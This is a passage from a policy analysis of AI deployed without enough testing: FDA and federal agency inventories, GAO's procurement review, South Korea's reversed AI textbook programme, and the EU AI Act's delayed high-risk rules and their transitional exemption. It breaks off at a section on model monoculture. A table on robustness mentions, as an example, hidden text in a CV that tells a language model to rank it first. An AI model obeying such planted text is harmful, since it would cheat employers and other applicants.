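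The FDA launched Elsa ten months before the safeguards became compulsory, but the deadline may have made little difference. The agency could argue that Elsa is not high-impact because scientists, not Elsa, decide whether a drug is safe. The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, also rarely uses the high-impact label. In 2024 the department listed more uses of AI than any other agency but put only four in the riskier categories of the time. FedScoop found that none of those four was listed as high-impact in the department's next inventory.

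The push for Elsa may also be weakening. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that leadership turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain by July 2026.

### Thirteen purchases and few lessons

GAO's review of AI purchases shows how speed and testing trade off when an agency signs a contract. It covered 13 acquisitions at four agencies: four each at the defence and homeland security departments, three at the VA and two at GSA. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they are not a representative sample of federal AI purchases.

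| Choice | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let a supplier propose AI, instead of first defining a need | Faster upgrades | Contract may say nothing about AI, so prices can rise or accuracy can fall unnoticed |
| Use an existing contract, instead of a new one | Faster purchase | Less room for terms that suit the job |
| Use an agreement outside normal purchasing rules | Attracts companies that avoid government work | Less accountability and transparency |

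The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for coping with natural disasters, but could not meet its deadlines by awarding a new contract. It used an existing contract instead, and as a result could not require the supplier to test the system after the award. FEMA's choice was understandable, since senior Department of Veterans Affairs officials told the Government Accountability Office that a normal contract can take two years, by which time the technology is no longer innovative.

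Officials at every agency also struggled to work out how to test AI and to find enough technical experts. Agencies failed to learn from each other's projects, or even from their own. The VA dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Nobody wrote down the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not document this. FEMA extended its use of the supplier for a year and has since retired the tool.

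None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons, and all four accepted GAO's recommendation to require it. These contracts predate M-25-21, so the 2025 push to buy faster did not cause the weaknesses, but agencies had not yet fixed them when the push began.

### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, not counting the military and intelligence services. They classed 445 of these (12.3 per cent) as high-impact. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Before the deadline, MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment.

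The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. The results are in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it complied; one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Said it complied; filled in the safeguard details for 90 deployed uses and withdrew or retired 4 |
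| NASA | Said its one use had safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one use; gave no details of an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet comply |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory |

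Three more agencies had found no high-impact uses. FedScoop gave no total for the agencies that complied. Among those it described as having high-impact uses, only Labor and the VA claimed full compliance without an obvious gap in their inventories. The VA's result is more impressive because it has far more high-impact uses than any other agency. But a completed form shows only that an official described a test, and the test may have been poor. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 inventory had less detail on risk than the previous one.

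Waivers were very rare. In the one example FedScoop gave, the Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some real corrections. The department retired three high-impact uses, including a score that estimated whether immigrants would abscond and a tool for screening résumés, but did not say that missing safeguards were the reason. It also moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that exempts it from the minimum checks. It removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool used by travellers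 without explanation, and deleted the safeguard details it had published for that tool.

The deadline made agencies re-examine their systems, probably led them to retire a few sooner, and let outsiders see which agencies were late. But it only weakly restrained unsafe deployment, because agencies missed it without any visible penalty and could avoid the checks by relabeling their systems.

### A principal basis

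Agencies decided that 110 of the AI uses they listed were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. They accepted about four times as many as high-impact. Brookings also matched entries across two years and found that 85 per cent of the riskier uses it could match kept their label, but 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For over half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

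In August 2026 the government's personnel office turned this reasoning into advice. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), it told "overly cautious" agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, as long as an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets a job, without any of the minimum checks.

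His objection is a good one. The AI saves little time if an official reads all 300 applications, but an official who reads only the summaries is using the AI as a principal basis for the decision, whatever the label. The personnel office could find out how much the summaries affect decisions by having officials judge a sample of applications with and without the summaries and counting how often their choices change. That would be a pre-deployment test, which the office has advised agencies they generally don't need to run.

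### Rivalry or savings?

M-25-21 opens with the president's aim of "global AI dominance" and tells agencies to favour American products. But it names no rival, and the reasons it gives for adopting AI are mostly better services, efficiency and value for taxpayers. Brookings notes that three administrations in a row have wanted more AI in government, so some of the growth would have come anyway.

The desire to save money explains the haste in the two documented uses much better than competition with China does. The VA tool was used to carry out an order to cut spending. Elsa was used in a health department whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promised Congress he would "do more with less". Neither project was a response to anything a foreign government had launched. Rivalry with China probably mattered more to the White House's general support for AI and its distrust of rules.

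Cost-cutting also directly affects safeguards, because they need staff. Federal agencies advertised 318 technical jobs calling for AI skills in 2024. Brookings found that they had advertised only 160 full-time posts explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an information technology manager at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant network monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Those controls can stop an agent from opening the wrong files, but they won't reveal that it has misjudged a farmer's application. Rojas also cited China and Russia as a reason for the United States to regulate AI.

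## South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's hurried AI textbook programme met much more resistance than the American programmes. Schools began using the textbooks in March 2025, and on 4 August, after one term, the National Assembly voted to strip them of their legal status as textbooks.

### What the books did

The AI textbooks were a flagship project of President Yoon Suk Yeol. Private publishers developed them to a design that the education ministry set out in its 2023 plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안*. Each book was a web service that tested what a pupil knew, chose exercises to match and offered help from an AI tutor. Pupils who struggled would go back to basic concepts, while faster ones would move on to essays and discussions.

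One of the ministry's sample screens is for a third-grader who gets 92 per cent of simple additions right but only 55 per cent of two-digit subtractions. The child sees a message that learning to borrow from the tens column would raise the second score to 80 per cent. The teacher's dashboard sorts the class into pupils whose results are rising or falling, suggests why a pupil's results have fallen and proposes extra work. Parents also get a dashboard. To do this, the software would record how long pupils worked, which topics they skipped and whether they retried questions they had got wrong.

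The first books covered maths and English for the third and fourth grades of elementary school, and maths, English and computer science for the first year of middle and high school. The ministry showed reporters 76 approved titles a few months before the launch, according to The Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms*. It had planned to add Korean, science, social studies, and technology and home economics by 2028. After objections, it held back Korean and home economics and postponed science and social studies to 2027, as World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports.

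### The wish to be first

The government wanted to be the first in the world to bring AI textbooks fully into public education, according to the foreword of *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2023), a study for the state foundation that reviews maths textbooks. The ministry's plan quotes a British education secretary who called South Korea an AI power that Britain could learn from.

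South Korea was motivated more by a desire for prestige than by fear of any particular rival. Its AI textbook plan describes digital schooling in the United States, Australia, Singapore, Japan and Estonia, but does not warn that any of them is about to overtake South Korea. The plan's main reasons are domestic. A teacher with dozens of pupils cannot give each one individual lessons, and families were spending more and more on private tuition.

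The date came from the school calendar, as a new national curriculum was due to reach these grades in March 2025. Publishers were also writing new printed textbooks for that curriculum, so pupils would still have had up-to-date books if the AI versions had come a year late, and the delay would have done little harm.

### Eighteen months instead of thirty-three

In January 2025 Kang Kyung-sook, a member of the National Assembly who opposed the programme, asked the education minister why it was so rushed. The technology news site Rest of World reported the figures she gave:

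| Stage | Printed textbooks | AI textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
| Official review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation in schools | 6 months | 3 months |
| Total | 33 months | 18 months |

The ministry's timetable supports her. The ministry planned to issue guidelines to developers in August 2023, receive finished books by May 2024 and announce the review results in August 2024, which left about nine months for development and three for review.

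Yoon, Park and colleagues describe how officials planned to complete the review in the time available. Publishers would check their own books and submit a report, so that reviewers had less to do. A legal review found that reviewers could consult these reports but still had to do the basic check of a book's content. The ministry's review plan adopted the self-checks and also allowed the same people to carry out two stages of the review together. In a survey of 34 publishers and reviewing experts, publishers welcomed the self-checks, while the content experts warned against neglecting the review of content. Publishers also complained that they had too little time to develop the books, and doubted that anyone could usefully review the AI features before pupils had generated much data.

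The ministry also proposed dropping the inspection of finished samples. The foundation replied that this was probably acceptable because a later check in schools would find remaining faults, though it worried that reviewers would run short of time. The school check was the closest thing in the plan to pre-deployment testing. Teachers were to try the approved books from September 2024 to February 2025 to see whether the functions worked and the service was stable. But schools would choose their books in September and October, before the teachers had finished.

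Kang said schools had only three months to prepare. If that is right, approval must have slipped from August to about the end of November, leaving at most half the planned time for any trial of the approved books. The reviewers had been counting on that trial period.

The ministry had been more patient with an earlier generation of digital textbooks, which did not use AI. It tried them in 296 research schools between 2014 and 2017 and evaluated the effects before offering them to ordinary schools. Because this normal practice is on record, the evidence of a shortcut is stronger than in most of the other cases. Despite the trials, the earlier books did not become popular. In 2022 only 13.1 per cent of pupils in the upper four grades of elementary school opened them, with 15.2 per cent in middle schools and 8.7 per cent in high schools.

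### Costs, take-up and complaints

The government spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) on the programme, according to Rest of World, and publishers invested about 800 billion won ($567 million). The public spending included equipment and teacher training, some of which schools can use for other purposes. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, a Korea Herald report (Choi, 2025), puts the government's allocation for 2024 alone at 533.3 billion won.

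Kang's data show that 37 per cent of schools used the books in the first term of 2025 and 19 per cent, or 2,095 schools, in the second. Choi puts the first-term figure at around 30 per cent. These figures don't measure how much pupils used the books, since a school may count as an adopter if one grade uses one title.

Pupils, teachers and parents complained of factual errors, privacy risks, too much screen time and extra work. These are individual accounts, so they show that some schools had trouble but not how many. Ko Ho-dam, a high school student on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems delayed all the classes and that the lessons did not adapt to his level. Lee Hyun-joon, a maths teacher, found it hard to follow pupils' progress, one of the dashboard's main purposes. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher, said the books saved time and helped struggling pupils,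 but he thought the programme had failed because the government rushed it.

A proper trial would probably have caught the technical faults. A few dozen schools could have had whole classes log in at once and recorded how many minutes of each lesson they lost. Fixing the faults would not have answered the objection to screens, because children would still have been looking at a tablet.

The publishers said that they followed national security rules and stored no personal data. The claim about personal data seems to conflict with the ministry's design, which had publishers manage records of each pupil's work and listed region, sex and emotional state among the data they might collect. The publishers may have meant that they kept these records without names. The design did forbid them to send data abroad or use it for their other products.

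### From compulsory to optional

Opposition began before any pupil had used the books. In November 2024 a teachers' union and civic groups sued the education minister for abuse of authority, partly because the books were to be compulsory. On 26 December, shortly after impeaching Yoon for trying to impose martial law, the National Assembly voted to reclassify the textbooks as "educational materials". According to Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'*, this would have ended schools' duty to adopt them. The acting president vetoed the bill, but in January the government gave way on compulsory use and made the first year a voluntary trial.

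Yoon lost office in April 2025. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, had promised during the campaign to rescind the policy, and the ruling Democratic Party passed a new version of the bill two months after he won. The law now limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology". Schools may still use the AI books as supplementary material, but the books lost the funding that came with textbook status. One computer science teacher told Choi that using them in class had become "almost impossible".

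Several publishers had sued the ministry in April, blaming low adoption and policy changes for their losses. After the August vote, their joint committee planned to file a constitutional complaint and seek damages.

South Korea reversed course five months after launching the textbooks, whereas Australia's government kept averaging incomes for more than four years. Korean teachers and parents could see the textbooks failing in class, and a hostile majority in parliament was ready to act on their complaints. Schools could also go back to printed books. Benefit claimants in Australia had no such alternative, and few could tell how the department had calculated their debts.

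### Did politics end the trial too early?

The publishers argue that politicians ended the programme before anyone could evaluate it. Hwang Geun-sik, who chairs their committee, told Asia Business Daily in 2025 that the Assembly could settle the books' legal status once their effectiveness had been verified, and that a month-old government did not need to decide so urgently. Other defenders wanted to extend the trial by a year. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing said the books could help children who have disabilities, speak little Korean or live in rural areas with few services.

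The publishers are right that four months is too short to find out whether children learn more maths. The Assembly first voted before the launch, so it cannot have based that decision on evidence from classrooms. But the government had also been willing to act without that evidence. It planned studies lasting one, three, five and ten years, all starting after the books had reached schools nationwide. The test the publishers were asking for should have come before the original mandate.

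Politics also cannot fully explain the low take-up. Most schools declined the books in the first term, when Yoon's appointees still ran the ministry and the books were still classed as textbooks. Some head teachers may have held back because the Assembly had already tried to downgrade the books. The later fall in take-up to 19 per cent is weaker evidence about quality, since by then the law had removed the funding.

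The voluntary year could have tested whether the textbooks improved learning. Roughly 4,000 schools took part in the first term. The ministry could have given the books to half of them, chosen at random, in March 2025 and to the rest a year later, then set both groups the same maths test. The result would have been useful to both supporters and opponents of the policy. *AIDT 교육의 비판적 고찰* (Park and Song, 2025), a critical study of the policy, recommends using the books only as auxiliary material until there has been enough discussion and preparation. The new law allows schools to do this if they can find the money.

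### Korean schools in late 2026

The reversal hurt the industry the programme was supposed to build. Park (2026) reported in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, a November article in the Korean technology newspaper Electronic Times, that publishers including Chunjae and MiraeN had cut developers and other staff. In the first nine months of 2026, Visang Education spent 37.3 per cent less on research than a year earlier and i-Scream Media spent 66 per cent less, although sales and profits rose at both. Some of that fall would be normal after a large development project ends. But the education and industry ministries had no new policies to support educational technology, and a bill to promote it had stalled. People in the industry feared losing ground to China and Singapore.

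Rushing therefore seems to have slowed adoption, which is consistent with the earlier argument about unreliable systems and trust in cases where users can refuse. Kim, the teacher who liked the books, said of the government's policy changes, "We no longer trust the government." The next ministry that wants schools to buy AI software will have to persuade teachers like him, as well as publishers that lost money by relying on the government's timetable.

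The government still aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, published in February 2026, sets out that goal and cites American and Chinese plans in its opening pages. AI is also still entering schools in other ways. Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+'s *AI浸透の韓国、体育にも 個人情報の収集・蓄積に懸念* (2026) describes an "AI physical education classroom" at a public elementary school in Seoul, where sensors count pull-ups, and reports worries about the personal data that such systems collect.

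In a 2025 survey cited in Kwon's *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'* (2026), 67.6 per cent of adolescents had used AI in the previous week, while schools still taught little about it. General chatbots do not go through even the shortened form of textbook review. In December 2026 the ministry announced that it would give university students free access to paid AI services from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026).

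## The European Union's delay of its high-risk AI rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes rules that would make companies test AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, lending and deciding who gets benefits, before selling it. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July, days before that date, EU legislators postponed them to December 2027.

Legislators voted on this delay in public, so its dates and official reasons are easier to establish than in most of the other cases. Its effects are harder to judge because most of the extra time has not passed yet.

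### What the Act requires of a hiring tool

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is used for a listed purpose, and the list includes employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and the product needs an outside assessment.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out what the software company would have to do:

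| Duty | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, including those from misuse, and test the tool before sale against thresholds set in advance |
| Data quality | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias, for instance because most past recruits were men |
| Records | Keep technical documents for ten years, and make the tool log its own operation |
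| Information | Tell customers how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, overrule and stop the tool, and stay alert to the habit of trusting it too much |
| Accuracy and robustness | Keep performance consistent and resist manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV telling a language model to rank it first |
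| Conformity assessment | Show that the tool meets all these requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark that regulated products carry in Europe |

The testing duty is close to pre-deployment testing in the strict sense. The company might decide, for example, that the shortlist must include at least 90 per cent of the women and at least 90 per cent of the men whom experienced recruiters consider suitable. It must choose this threshold before it sees the results. The Act does not set the number and requires only that thresholds be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

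The company would also assess its own tool. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. The company's assessment would resemble the self-checks by South Korea's textbook publishers, but a European regulator can later demand the documents and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The supermarket would also have duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* lists. It must put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, and suspend it and alert the regulator if the tool seems dangerous. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool and keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short. If an applicant discovers after eight months that the tool reported a gap in her employment history that didn't exist, the supermarket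 may already have deleted the record that would prove it.

American agencies could drop the high-impact label by arguing that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The European Act exempts systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate people's personal characteristics. A tool that ranks job applicants does this, so its maker could not claim the exemption on the grounds that a recruiter makes the final choice.

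The Act would have covered some of the earlier failures but not others. The Dutch model that scored benefit applications would have counted as high-risk. Robodebt probably would not have, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not software that only carries out rules written by people, such as income averaging.

### From the Draghi report to the delay

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on European competitiveness in September 2024. He blamed much of Europe's weak productivity on its failure to profit from digital technology, and wanted its industries to adopt AI much faster. He complained that Europe had around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators in digital networks. A year later he called for pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better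 understood.

Companies and governments pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause, and in November France and Germany proposed a one-year delay. The American government had been criticizing European technology rules since February 2025, when Vice President Vance warned an audience in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

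Rivalry therefore affected the Act both because Europeans feared falling behind the United States and China and because the United States wanted fewer obstacles for its own companies in Europe. Only the fear of falling behind is a reason for Europe to hurry its own deployment.

The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). (An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.) Under this proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other help were ready, with final dates in case that never happened. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over the list of regulated products, recounted in Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, delayed the deal until 7 May.

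Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a law firm's summary, describes its publication on 24 July as "at the very last minute". The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates:

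| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators left the duties in the hiring example almost unchanged. They also kept weaker forms of two requirements that the Commission had wanted to drop. Companies must still help their staff learn about AI, though they need not guarantee any level of knowledge. A company that decides its listed system is not high-risk must still enter it in a public database, but with less detail than before.

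The changes for products go further. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Factory workers will lose little protection if those requirements arrive on time and really are equivalent, but if the Commission is late, neither set of rules will cover them.

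### The missing standards

The official reason for the delay is practical. A duty such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" gives engineers little guidance, so the EU relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that describe how to meet a legal requirement. Regulators presume that a company that follows these standards complies with the law. Without a standard, a company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

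According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished. If the rules had started on time, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 without any standards. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

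This is a good reason for some delay. A small company that spent heavily on its own interpretation might have had to start again when the standard appeared. Enforcement would also have been uneven, because two regulators could reasonably have disagreed about the appropriate level of accuracy for the same tool.

But the lack of standards doesn't explain why legislators postponed all of the duties, since several hardly depend on standards. The supermarket can tell applicants that software is ranking them, and keep its logs, without any technical standard. The EU's data protection authorities made a similar point in a joint opinion of January 2026, which encouraged legislators to keep the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The legislators could have brought in the simple duties in 2026 and postponed only those on accuracy, robustness and formal assessment.

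Fixed dates were probably an improvement on the Commission's plan. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and under that plan a late standard could have given those companies more time. Now the rules start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. But legislators have already shown they will move a fixed date if enough companies are unprepared.

### The fear of falling behind

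The competitive argument for the delay is that Europe will fall behind if its companies must do paperwork that American and Chinese companies avoid. The new law barely mentions this argument and names no rival country. It attributes the delay to missing standards, unprepared authorities and higher costs. But competitiveness was the main theme of the political campaign, and supporters cited it when they welcomed the law.

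The high-risk duties cannot have caused the gap that Draghi described, because they had never applied. Fear of future rules may have put off some investors, but that is hard to measure. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so an American hiring tool would face the same duties there as a German one. A large American supplier could still spread the cost of compliance over more customers and improve its product at home first. The law tries to reduce this disadvantage for small European firms by simplifying their paperwork.

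The possible cost of the rules to the wider economy is smaller than talk of falling behind suggests, because most uses of AI are not high-risk. A factory that schedules deliveries with AI, or an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot, has none of the high-risk duties. If Draghi is right that many more European businesses need to use AI, rules on hiring and credit scoring can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

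The delay is more useful to particular industries. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports relief among banks, which use AI to decide whom to lend to. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products reasonably complained that they might have to prove the same thing under two laws. The new law lets the Commission remove such duplication where the other law protects people equally well. Removing duplicate tests is better than delaying them, because they would still be wasteful in 2028.

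Some who consider the Act too strict are also disappointed. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU asks too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. This is a fair criticism of the competitive case for the delay, because if the duties would hold Europe back in 2026, they will probably do so in December 2027 too.

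Critics on the other side say that the EU has weakened people's rights to please industry and Washington. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society organisations protested against the wider package of digital changes, which included the delay. Their strongest point about the delay is that, for 16 more months, a job applicant rejected by a faulty tool will have no assurance that anyone tested it. Supporters reply that the duties will still apply later, and that people gain little from rules that companies can't follow and regulators can't enforce. That reply works for someone who applies for a job in 2029, provided the rules start on time and cover the tool used.

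The sequence of events does not show which motive mattered more. In July 2025, after the standards bodies had missed their first deadline, a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. By November the Commission had proposed one, but in between the second deadline had passed and political pressure had grown. The missing standards would probably have forced some postponement even without foreign competition. Rivalry is a more likely explanation than the missing standards for why legislators kept so little on the original timetable, though no published document proves it.

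### A reward for launching early

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the rules do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. New product laws seldom apply to goods already sold, and this exemption means employers and hospitals do not have to switch off working systems as soon as the rules start.

The exemption was in the original Act, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026, as the old text in activeMind.legal's *Article 111* shows. By moving the start of the rules, legislators also moved the cut-off. They explained, too, that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company has lawfully sold a single copy before the cut-off, it can go on selling more copies of the same design without meeting the new duties. For the hiring tool, the result is as follows:

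| History of the tool | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| First sold in September 2026 and never redesigned | No, although they would have applied at once under the original dates |
| One copy sold on 1 December 2027, and 5,000 identical copies in 2029 | No, not to any of them |
| First copy sold on 2 December 2027 | Yes, from the first day |
| First sold in 2026 and significantly redesigned in March 2028 | Yes, from the redesign |
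| First sold in 2026, intended for public authorities and never redesigned | Yes, by 2 August 2030 |

The exemption covers both the software company that makes a hiring tool and the supermarket that uses it. In 2029, one shop might have to tell applicants about its hiring tool, while the shop next door would not because its tool is two years older.

The clause gives companies a reason to hurry even if they have no foreign rival. A company that plans to launch in January 2028 could avoid the whole cost of compliance by launching in November 2027, and the easiest way to gain two months may be to shorten testing. The law itself creates this reward for shipping early, whereas in the earlier illustration with two states the reward came from getting ahead of a competitor.

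The length of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, equates this with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its purpose. A cosmetic change, such as correcting the colour of a button, would not qualify. No court has settled whether replacing the language model inside a hiring tool would, but it probably would because the new model may rank people differently.

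Suppliers of language models often replace them within months, so many tools built on them may lose the exemption quickly. A tool's maker could avoid that by keeping the old model, even when a newer one is more accurate and harder to trick. The clause could discourage updates that would make a system safer. The exemption lasts longest for simple scoring software that needs no changes for years.

It is too early to know whether companies will rush to launch systems before the high-risk rules apply. An unusual number of launches in the autumn of 2027, followed by very few in early 2028, would be good evidence that they did. Interviews with testing staff could then establish whether they had less time than usual.

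The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. This makes sense for services that people cannot refuse, but the deadline is late. A benefits system launched in September 2026 could run for almost four years before the duties apply, about as long as Robodebt ran.

### What protects people until then

Other laws still apply to the hiring tool in the meantime. EU law already forbids employers to discriminate by sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, whether a person or a program ranks the applicants. If an applicant can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Older labour laws, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* confirms remain in force, may also require employers to inform or consult staff before introducing AI.

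Data protection law partly protects people against decisions that software makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning may well cover a recruiter who reads only the twenty CVs that software ranked highest.

Parts of the AI Act also apply. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, including most software meant to detect employees' emotions at work. The delay did not cover its rules for developers of general-purpose models. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission began enforcing new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, including one that requires organisations to label deepfakes. Banks must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

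Most of these laws help only after something has gone wrong, and only if the victim finds out. The Dutch fine over the use of nationality came after families had lost their benefits. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked anyone else, so she may never have enough facts to bring a discrimination case. No other law fully replaces the high-risk duties, which would require somebody to look for bias before anyone applies and would leave documents for a regulator to inspect.

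### Apply AI

The EU is encouraging organisations to use more AI while it postpones these duties. The Commission published its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025, six weeks before it proposed the delay. The strategy directs about €1 billion from existing programmes to public administration and to industries from health care to defence. The Commission also asks companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first" policy, which means considering AI as a possible solution whenever they make important decisions.

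The Pentagon uses the same phrase, but the European version is much milder. It tells organisations to weigh risks as well as benefits, and it does not set a 30-day deadline or offer to waive tests. The strategy also supports hospitals and small firms that want to try AI with expert help, which could make deployment safer. In its proposal for the delay, the European Commission cited the strategy as part of its commitment to applying the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way.

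A hospital that follows the advice and buys diagnostic software in 2026 will do so before the high-risk duties apply. The transitional clause may then exempt that software for as long as its design stays the same, although public hospitals may have to comply by 2030. Medical device law still requires evidence that the software is safe, but a private employer who follows the same advice and buys a hiring tool has no comparable check to rely on, so job applicants are less protected than patients.

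Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has since argued for rules herself, saying in October 2026 that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If she is right, postponing the rules on hiring and credit also delays some of that trust, though people who need a job or a loan often cannot refuse the AI systems that assess them, even if they distrust them.

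### Since the summer of 2026

Several events since the law took effect have strengthened the case for checking AI, but none has led the EU to reconsider the dates for its high-risk rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, after AI agents had attacked European computer systems. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and what they have changed. These demands concern the rules for the most advanced models. Failures in high-risk systems, such as a hiring tool that ranks women too low, get less press coverage.

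The Commission is still preparing for December 2027. It has published a draft form that public bodies and some companies will have to use to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using the system. It wants comments by 15 January 2027 and has invited organisations to try the form. Meanwhile, a special envoy appointed in June is working on a strategy to get more AI into European industry.

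The standards are the most likely cause of another delay. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after their launch, which would leave companies only three months to use it before the first duties apply. If most of the standards are still missing by then, companies could repeat the argument they made in 2025. A second postponement would move the cut-off in Article 111 again and exempt another group of systems from the tests.

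## Reliance on a few AI models across an economy

Once the European Union's high-risk rules apply, the maker of a hiring tool will have to test it, but nobody will have to test what happens if most employers in a country buy it. An applicant whom one employer misjudges can normally apply to another, but this doesn't help much if the next employer uses the same software.

Model monoculture occurs when many organisations rely on the same model, or on a few similar ones. The same error can then recur wherever the model is used. An outage or security flaw can affect all users at once, and a supplier or government can cut off their access. Pre-deployment testing reveals little about these dangers because it usually covers one organisation at a time.

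### Why hurried buyers choose the same models

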